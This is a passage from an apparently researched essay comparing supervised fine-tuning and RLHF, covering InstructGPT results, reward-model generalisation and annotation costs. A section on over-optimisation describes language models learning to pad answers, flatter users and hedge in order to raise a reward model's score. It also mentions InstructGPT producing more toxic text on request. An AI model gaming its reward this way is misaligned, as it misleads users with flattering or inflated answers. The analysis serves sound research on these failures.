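The SFT baseline, which trained on contractors' demonstrations and no comparisons, also beat both the FLAN and T0 models. Contractors preferred the FLAN model to the baseline only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. Both models therefore lost about seven times in ten to a model trained on one-seventieth as many examples, though Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse". Long answers don't explain the result, since half of the demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own requests were 18 tokens or shorter.

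InstructGPT in turn beat the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time. Running the reward model's formula backwards gives a rough way to put these results on one scale, because it turns a preference rate $p$ into a gap in quality:

$$d = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Comparison | FLAN: rate | FLAN: gap | T0: rate | T0: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline preferred to the mixture model | 70.2% | 0.9 | 73.2% | 1.0 |
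| InstructGPT preferred to the SFT baseline | 73.4% | 1.0 | 73.4% | 1.0 |
| Prediction from adding the two gaps | 87% | 1.9 | 88% | 2.0 |
| InstructGPT preferred to the mixture model, measured directly | 78% | 1.3 | 79% | 1.3 |

Part of InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN model came from better requests and human-written answers, before any comparisons entered its training, but these results don't establish how much. The two steps are about the same size, which suggests around half. Added together, though, they imply that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, and it did so 78% of the time. If the measured total of 1.3 is right, the first step could account for anywhere from about a fifth to about two-thirds of the lead, depending on which of the other two results one trusts.

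Even an exact split would not isolate the effect of the comparisons, because the later stages of training also used far more customer requests. Ouyang and colleagues did not run two experiments that would have helped: plain SFT on demonstrations for many more customer requests, and RLHF on FLAN's requests.

### Home advantage

The test requests came from customers who had contributed no training data. But these customers used the same service and had written their requests for earlier InstructGPT models, so the requests were of the same kinds as those used in training, in similar proportions. Most of the judges were contractors who had also supplied the demonstrations and rankings, and they followed guidelines from the same researchers.

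Ouyang and colleagues checked for both kinds of advantage, but only against GPT-3. They repeated the test on requests customers had sent to plain GPT-3, many of which were unfinished documents for the model to continue. The results were much the same, except that the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. They also hired new contractors who had not taken a screening test or helped produce the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did.

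The reward model also predicted new people's choices fairly well. When the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained it on four, it predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups it had trained on. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But the new contractors came from the same two hiring platforms as the original ones, so they may well have shared their idea of a good answer.

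FLAN's own evaluation also favored it. Wei and colleagues tested it on held-out public datasets of the same general type as its training data, and it beat GPT-3 on all four datasets of factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. Such tests give full marks to a correct two-word answer, but a contractor comparing that answer with a helpful paragraph might well choose the paragraph. Which test matters more depends on what people want from a model, and the 18% and 57% figures describe only OpenAI's early customers.

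### What people ask chatbots now

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of them. The sample had about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Over about a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance, which includes workout plans and hobby ideas, stayed at around 29%. Tutoring makes up about 10% of all messages, according to a summary of the study by UNU C3, part of the United Nations University.

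These categories don't match the ones OpenAI used in 2022, so the shares can't be compared directly. Still, the newer figures seem to show somewhat more overlap with the old datasets. Seeking information is close to question answering, which FLAN covers well. According to UNU C3's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about two-thirds of writing requests are for editing, translating, summarising or otherwise reworking text. FLAN also included translation and summarisation. Adding the 24% of use for seeking information to two-thirds of the 24% for writing gives about 40% of use that at least loosely resembles the older tasks.

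That count is generous. Someone who asks what to look for in a health plan wants an explanation and probably has follow-up questions, whereas FLAN's factual questions have short answers. Editing someone's cover letter is also very different from matching a reference translation. The old datasets contain almost nothing like practical guidance, because the right answer depends on the person asking. The mismatch that Ouyang and colleagues described therefore remains, but it is now more about the kind of answer people want than the subject they ask about.

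The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out businesses and developers who build on the models. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small share of conversations, but that would be a poor guide to the needs of a company building a coding assistant.

### The dispute over RLHF and SFT

After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, people argued about how much of it was due to RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, wrote that imitation "works nearly as well" as RLHF. As evidence, Christiano noted that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, trained with supervised learning. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and that supervised training on good dialogues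 would have had a very similar effect.

One commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter later cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public and had probably not been through RLHF. This is weak evidence, because people were guessing about how Sydney had been trained. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

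The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is also confounded. According to a commenter in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning on the model answers that human reviewers rated highest. Both models therefore learned from human judgements, and comparing them mostly shows the difference between two ways of using those judgements. The models may also have had different training data. For both reasons, a modest difference between them is weak evidence that preference feedback contributes little.

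A more useful suggestion from the discussion was that the two methods produce good answers about equally often, and that RLHF mainly helps by avoiding bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, bear on this. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT baseline and 69% for InstructGPT. The gap between SFT and InstructGPT varied a good deal with the prompt. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, SFT scored 26% and InstructGPT 49%. When that instruction was combined with the standard prompt, they scored 21% and 32%. InstructGPT scored highest with all three prompts, and the SFT baseline always scored close to GPT-3.

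So RLHF substantially improved this particular SFT model. But Christiano's claim was about good dialogues, and the baseline was trained on about 13,000 mostly short demonstrations. Better demonstrations might have closed much of the gap. The 2022 experiment doesn't rule this out, and LIMA's later success against text-davinci-003 is some evidence for it, although LIMA used a different base model.

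### What InstructGPT lost

InstructGPT's training also made it worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. Ability lost by training a model to behave as intended is called an alignment tax. The clearest losses were on the reading tests SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and on translation from French. DROP questions require a little reasoning, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models and measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

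| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English with worked examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

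Plain RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD 2.0 by over 20 points. Mixing in GPT-3's original training text during RLHF recovered most of that loss without much effect on contractors' preferences. With worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on this mix matched GPT-3 on SQuAD 2.0. On DROP without worked examples, adding the text barely helped.

The DROP results also show that training on comparisons wasn't the only cause. The SFT baseline, which had no such training, lost almost 12 points. With worked examples it scored slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task. I think the most likely explanation is a change in style. A model that has learned to answer like an assistant may write a sentence where the test expects a number, and a few examples may then be enough to correct this.

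Plain RLHF, by contrast, stayed well below GPT-3 even with worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues tried to prevent the loss by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a penalty 100 times the usual size still didn't restore the scores, and the reward model rated the answers lower. When they trained that model for twice as long, with pretraining text included, its scores on both reading tests fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it. The loss therefore seems to depend on how long and how hard developers train, as well as on what data they mix in.

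Longpre and colleagues saw this trade-off as a reason to keep working on instruction mixtures. They thought human feedback had produced strong results on open-ended requests but weakened performance on many traditional language tasks. They also cited Flan-PaLM, Google's PaLM trained on Flan 2022, as a sign that a mixture alone can lead people to prefer a model's open-ended answers. The FLAN and T0 models' improvement over plain GPT-3 is consistent with that. Neither result shows that a mixture can match preference feedback, and Longpre and colleagues called it an open question how far developers could get without paying for human demonstrations or ratings.

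### Comparing open datasets

A year after InstructGPT, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve instruction datasets. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset and on two mixtures. They used SFT alone, without comparisons, so the differences between the models come from the requests and answers in the training data. They tested each model on five benchmarks and 805 open-ended requests, for which GPT-4 chose between the model's answer and one from text-davinci-003. The last column averages all six results.

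| Training data | Average answer length in the data | MMLU | Preferred to text-davinci-003 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2% | 20.9 |
| Flan 2022 (sample of 100,000) | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2% | 29.8 |
| Dolly | 91 | 45.6 | 13.7% | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1% | 36.9 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5% | 42.0 |
| Mixture of human-written data | – | 50.2 | 35.0% | 39.2 |
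| The same mixture plus model-written data | – | 49.3 | 56.5% | 45.2 |

Flan 2022 gave the best score on MMLU, up from 42.3 for the base model, but the worst on open-ended requests. OpenAssistant did almost the reverse. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with various chatbots that users had shared, did best on open-ended requests and nearly as well as Flan 2022 on MMLU. Some of the models that wrote its answers had probably been trained with RLHF, so ShareGPT may have passed on some of the benefit of preference feedback.

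The Flan model's win rate of 3.2% on open-ended requests probably exaggerates how bad its answers were. How often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in them. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting words, however, and longer answers may be more useful. OpenAssistant also had a small advantage, since 188 of the 805 requests came from its own evaluation set.

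GPT-4's preferences didn't always match human ratings. GPT-4 preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-written mixture. But the 65-billion-parameter model seemed to do better when human raters marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it dealt with the request and had no significant errors or repetition.

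Training on instruction datasets also made models worse at some tasks. Flan 2022 lowered LLaMA's score on a coding test from 28.6 to 16.8, and Super-NaturalInstructions lowered its score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 4.0. OpenAssistant and ShareGPT each lowered its score on questions in other languages by about 10 points or more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models lost skills that their new training data rarely used, a problem much like the one Ouyang and colleagues had with RLHF.

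Combining datasets avoided the worst of these losses. By the dataset sizes Wang and colleagues list, about 80% of the human-written mixture came from converted datasets and the rest from Dolly and OpenAssistant. That smaller share raised the win rate from Flan 2022's 3.2% to 35.0%, while the MMLU score fell by less than half a point. The larger mixture had the best average, although it came first on only two of the six tests.

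Ouyang and colleagues had recommended much the same after their own comparison. They noted that users sometimes want the tasks found in public datasets, and concluded that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both kinds of data.

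## Does preference feedback carry over to requests no one rated?

Preference feedback carries over to some requests no one rated, but how well depends on what is new about them. Reward models lose only a few points of accuracy when the judges, the language or the source of the text changes. Even the best reward models often score the worse answer higher when different requests call for different kinds of answer, and training too hard against any reward model eventually makes the answers worse. The argument against listing tasks also depends on judging an answer being easier than writing one, which is true of many requests but not all.

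### Is judging easier than writing?

A problem has a generation-verification gap if checking an answer is easier than producing one. In Sudoku, for example, checking a finished grid takes a minute or two, while filling one in can take an hour. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it themselves.

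This explains why people's comparisons are useful, but not why developers should train a reward model on them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons contain, and may lose some of it. Training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well. They prove that both methods produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same scoring rules and training finds the best solution in both cases.

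In practice, the reward model helped when the researchers trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version with plain DPO on people's comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 new summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge, the second version had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The lead stayed about the same when both versions trained on smaller shares of the comparisons. A round of the second method also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

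Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the benefit. Using nearly three times as many posts barely changed the results, so the benefit didn't come from the quantity of new summaries. It also persisted when a single model wrote all the summaries in the original comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data.

Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but solving the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If judging a summary is similarly easier than writing a good one, a few comparisons may be enough to learn a simple rule for scoring summaries. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all the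 models that fit the comparisons.

If this is right, the benefit should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which take very little planning, and the reward model raised the win rate by only about 1%. Second, they replaced the judge with the ROUGE-L score against a reference summary. A reward model can predict that score well only if it has effectively memorised the reference summaries, and a model that has memorised them could write them out itself. In this test, the reward model gave no benefit.

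These results fit the explanation well, but they all come from one task, and no people judged the summaries. A two-word summary may also leave little room for any method to improve. The experiments test two ways of using comparisons, so they don't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations.

One part of the explanation is in doubt. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO's implied reward was less accurate than a separate reward model, and suggested that this was because it has to represent something more complex. Razin and colleagues tested a similar idea on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. On new networks, a model trained with DPO's loss picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it could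 not produce any correct routes itself. A model can evidently learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them, so the lower accuracy on ordinary text probably has another cause, such as the implied reward's dependence on exact wording. The two-word and ROUGE-L results don't depend on this point.

### Where judging is as hard as writing

How easily people can judge a response depends on the request. Someone with no legal training can tell which of two legal memos reads better, but not which one misstates a precedent. Ouyang and colleagues generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip requests that needed expertise they didn't have, though contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they couldn't read. Skipping specialist requests kept bad judgements out of the data, but it also left fewer examples of them for training the reward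 model, and these are requests where a user may be least able to spot a mistake.

A different problem is that long answers can be hard to evaluate directly. Ouyang and colleagues mention summaries of whole books, which people can't check properly without reading the book. A reader in a hurry may choose the summary that sounds better informed. With the suitcase complaint, the judge can find the invented promise of compensation by rereading a short exchange, but a false claim about chapter 30 of a novel is much harder to catch.

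Giving the reward model more help can reduce the problem. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a reward model to look up outside evidence before it scores a long answer that depends on facts. With only 27,000 training examples, it clearly beat two earlier reward models on tests unlike its training data. But the need to look up evidence suggests that such answers are hard to judge, and people would also need time and sources to judge them.

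### InstructGPT's answers in French and about code

People have to rate answers even when judging them is easy, so the hope is that training on rated requests also improves answers to unrated ones. Ouyang and colleagues offered examples in French and about code as evidence. When asked in French for a story about a frog, GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. They also showed both models a short program for calculating binomial coefficients and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that wasn't quite correct.

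The researchers didn't count how often this worked, but they noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the request was in another language. GPT-3 could also do both kinds of task if the user worded the request carefully, and it answered the question about the list around half the time. The habit of treating a request as something to answer therefore seems to be what carried over. Supervised fine-tuning has the same "unlocking" effect, so the examples don't establish that comparisons were responsible.

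The habit of following instructions also carried over to harmful requests. When the researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is roughly to be expected, because the contractors had put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training.

### RLHF and SFT on unfamiliar requests

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They took versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with SFT alone and with SFT followed by RLHF, then tested them on requests increasingly unlike those in training. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

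They measured the generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar requests minus the score on unfamiliar ones:

$$G = s_{\text{familiar}} - s_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

A model can score higher than another on both rated and unrated requests without having a smaller gap between its two scores. If one model's score falls from 60 on rated requests to 45 on unrated ones, and another's falls from 50 to 35, both lose 15 points.

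Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, and the gap between Reddit and news performance was similar for the two methods. The same pattern held for general instructions when the test requests came from a range of public datasets. The gap was clearly smaller for RLHF only on the hardest test, where one request contained several steps that often depended on each other. The researchers suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as requests become less familiar, which would help explain why users like such models. That idea rests largely on one test set, and they describe their results as mixed.

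They also used the reward model for best-of-n, where the SFT model writes 16 answers and the one with the highest score is kept. Best-of-n beat RLHF on summaries but not on general instructions. Its score dropped from Reddit posts to news articles by the same amount as the SFT model's. The reward model therefore seems to have worked about as well on news as on Reddit posts, with the drop coming from the SFT model that wrote the summaries.

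RLHF made the summaries less varied. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, and the RLHF model's summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced variety further and lowered quality. This hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary, but it does to someone who wants ten ideas for a story, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for such uses. RLHF may not be the only cause. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in different ways, based on measures that include variety in the model's choice of the next token and in its finished answers.

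### Reward models in other languages

A reward model could be especially useful in languages for which nobody has collected comparisons. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve models that answered in another. They tested summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and dialogue in three of those languages. In the best cases, speakers of the target language preferred the improved model's answers to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time.

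With a large Google model as the judge, best-of-n had an average win rate of 58.8% for summarisation across all 30 pairs of different languages. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model on them did slightly worse, at 57.5%. Sometimes a reward model from another language worked better than one from the same language. The researchers suspect that a reward model learns to give particular words higher scores, which only a model writing in the same language can exploit. As weak support, they found that the words in a summary alone accounted for about 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages.

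This is useful for speakers of languages like Zulu, which have few human-written training examples, but it has limits. The base model must already understand both languages, and results were often worse when the researchers also had to translate the demonstrations. The task also stayed the same while the language changed. A good summary in English is usually still good when translated into Spanish, so this kind of transfer is easier than transfer from summaries to a different task, such as legal advice.

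### Reward models on unfamiliar requests

Other changes have similarly small effects. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which translating the requests lowered a reward model's accuracy by about two points. Two results from the work on InstructGPT and RLHF can go beside it:

| What changed | Accuracy on familiar cases | Accuracy after the change |
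|---|---|---|
| The people judging (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| Reddit posts became news articles (Kirk and colleagues) | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| The language of the requests (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*) | 72.3% | 70.3% |

InstructGPT's reward model was tested with new judges on familiar kinds of request, so the first row is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The drop in the second row may not be a real loss, because people agree less about news summaries, which lowers the best score any model could get.

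Tests with more demanding requests are less encouraging. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on chat, writing, reasoning and safety requests. Each of its 1,097 cases has four answers in different styles, along with requests that express different preferences, some of them paraphrased. The best model chose correctly between two answers 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, and picked the best of all four 49% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. A reward model that has learned one general idea of a good answer will struggle here, because the right answer for one user may be wrong for another. Reasoning requests were the hardest. On these, the best of the standard reward models, which output a single score, chose correctly between two answers only 66% of the time.

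Training a reward model on one set of subjects doesn't help it much with others. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained a reward model on three specialist domains and then tested it on ordinary chat, where its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.0%. The more usual method, training on all three domains together, lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 58.1%. On creative writing, the new method was 5.3 points better than the usual one at picking the best of several answers but 2.8 points worse at choosing between two. These gains are too small and inconsistent to justify assuming that a reward model will handle whatever users send.

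The failures may have gone unnoticed for a while because of how researchers tested reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight earlier tests, only one of which used new requests written by people. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models after RLHF.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses that fixed tests miss. They search a large pool of unlabelled requests for cases where two reward models disagree strongly. A trusted judge then decides only those cases, which greatly reduces the labelling needed. They also report systematic failures on unfamiliar requests.

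*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical reason for optimism. It proves a limit on how much worse an RLHF model can do on new data than on its training data. With $n$ training examples, the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the limit. But the proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features, and the data may not cover those features for a kind of request that nobody rated.

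### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Much of the recent evidence that reinforcement learning generalises well comes from training with a verifiable reward, which is a score from an automatic check such as a known answer or a program's test, rather than with human preferences. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to play a card game that involved combining four cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The model also learned to navigate city streets with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use directions such as "slightly left". In both cases the request stated the new rule.

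The researchers trained the same starting model further with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The card scores below are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps, all under the changed rules.

| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
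| Navigation described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse every time, and the model lost nearly all of its skill at navigation. The result is much like Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, in which a model ignored new names for the moves because the names had never changed in training. More varied demonstrations fixed that problem, so the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is probably too strong as a general statement about SFT. But the model trained with reinforcement learning also saw only one rule during training, and it improved, so reinforcement learning seems to generalize better from narrow data. It did need some SFT first, so that the model would answer in a consistent format that the checker could read.

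*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise explains the generalization gap in terms of the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close it. It also cites evidence that SFT on answers from another model matches or beats reinforcement learning in some cases.

A smaller experiment found that reinforcement learning added almost nothing after supervised fine-tuning. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training runs and used a program to grade its diagnoses. On a test set with new wordings and variants of the faults, supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score by 51.5 points on a 100-point scale. Subsequent reinforcement learning added 0.33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Reinforcement learning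 without any demonstrations raised the score by only 3.0 points.

After SFT, the model was still 14.5 points short of a perfect score, so it had room to improve. Sagtani and Garg suspect that its remaining mistakes were too consistent for their algorithm to learn from. The algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and learns from the differences in score. On 89 of the 163 test questions that the SFT model had not fully solved, three attempts all got the same score.

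Chu and colleagues changed the rules, so copying the old answers was bound to fail, while Sagtani and Garg mostly changed how the same kinds of fault appeared. The later study was small, with 60 steps of reinforcement learning, and its demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the questions also supplied the answers.

Neither study used human preferences or a reward model. Reward models grade unfamiliar answers less reliably than familiar ones, while automatic checks are equally reliable on both, so Chu and colleagues' results are an optimistic guide to how well RLHF would generalise. Sagtani and Garg's result doesn't show that preference feedback adds little, because nobody can write one perfect demonstration for a request such as a poem or career advice.

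### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model can also fail on familiar requests if training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar answers. In this failure, called over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against these and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored the results.

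The true score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, so that $d$ measures how far the answers have drifted. The true score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors in the reward model eat into it. As an invented example for best-of-n, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

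| Drift $d$ | Number of answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |

Picking the answer that the reward model scores highest works better with 150 answers than with 6, but with 22,000, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one the reward model has overrated. Reinforcement learning can lead to the same problem without generating 22,000 answers to one request, because it changes the model a little at every step.

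Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That figure is for a broad mix of requests, so each task doesn't necessarily need 2,000 comparisons of its own. Penalizing drift from the original model, as in InstructGPT, had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a better model for the same amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

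Gao and colleagues' true judge was a model trained on contractors' rankings, and its judgements were always consistent, unlike people's, so the exact numbers may not apply to real feedback. The general pattern has held up, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It also found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgements of the answers well. It's still hard to predict how many comparisons would prevent the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

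### Length, flattery and hedging

Over-optimisation often involves features that usually accompany good answers, such as length. People may prefer longer answers because they tend to contain more useful information. A reward model can then learn to reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models tended to write longer answers than the others. In the 2024 work on DPO, smaller models relied more on length, as did models that stayed close to their starting point during training. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because the models learned other shortcuts.

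Flattery can arise in the same way. If judges slightly prefer answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score whether or not the user is right. Lambert, citing research on both length and flattery, warns that the model picks up such biases directly from the comparisons and that over-optimisation amplifies them. Collecting more comparisons from the same judges wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

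InstructGPT had a related problem with hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result could not be predicted accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The reward model had apparently learned to score hedging highly without learning when it was appropriate.

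InstructGPT also accepted false premises, a mistake with a different cause. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe doing so helps the brain return from its altered state. GPT-3 had also accepted the premise, so preference feedback didn't create this problem, but it didn't fix it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few requests in the training set contained a false premise and that their models did not generalise well to such requests. Contractors could easily have judged the answers, since anyone can see that a reply should question the premise, but they rarely had the chance because customers rarely asked such questions.

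The researchers thought that collecting requests designed to trip up the model could greatly reduce both the hedging and the false-premise errors. But someone first has to notice that questions with false premises are a distinct kind of request and that the training set has too few of them, much as someone had to notice that LIMA's training set contained no dialogue.

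## How should a fixed annotation budget be spent?

For a single skill, a budget that covers fewer than about 1,000 examples is better spent on demonstrations. A larger budget should go mostly to comparisons, although the exact split matters less than one might expect. Whether to pay people at all can matter more than the split, since a model can now produce a comparison for a cent or two.

### What a comparison costs

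The price of a human comparison depends mainly on how long it takes. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people as they judged answers in conversations. Making a choice took just under a minute, and making a choice and explaining the reasons aloud took about six. At $31 an hour, the average for AI trainers, a choice costs about $0.50 and a choice with reasons about $3. At the $111 an hour that Mercor pays its experts, they cost about $1.75 and $11. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* gives a similar range for 2026, from around $1 to over $10 per prompt.

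Published figures are mostly at the low end. Raghavendra and colleagues use $0.67 per comparison, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports as the price paid through Google Cloud's annotation service. The estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues), which divides the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid crowdworkers by its roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Those workers did more than choose between two texts, because they were trying to provoke harmful answers from language models.

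Specialist annotators cost far more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and scored answers against a list of criteria 1,539 times. The researchers valued this work at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, counting some of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour and the rest at $1,000 an hour.

A price per label also leaves out much of the work of buying labels. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early labels, while the instructions are still changing. The buyer also needs a working training pipeline from the start, or the comparisons will be out of date before anyone can tell the supplier what is wrong with them.

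Model-written data costs a tiny fraction of this. In early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues, who already had the requests, paid 0.23 cents for each maths answer GPT-4o wrote and 0.11 cents for each comparison it made. Banerjee and colleagues paid 1.02 cents per comparison for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation, but those prices include writing the request and two answers, plus 32 votes on which answer is better. The votes account for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, so with a single vote, each of those comparisons would have cost about 0.05 cents.

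| What the money buys | Price of one (dollars) | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison, annotation service | 0.67 | the service's charge |
| Human comparison, crowdworkers | 1.30–1.55 | workers' pay only |
| Lawyer's judgement | about 16 | the estimated value of the lawyer's time |
| Demonstration by GPT-4o | 0.0023 | fees for using the model |
| Comparison by GPT-4o | 0.0011 | fees for using the model |
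| Comparison by smaller open models | 0.010–0.019 | request, two answers and 32 votes |

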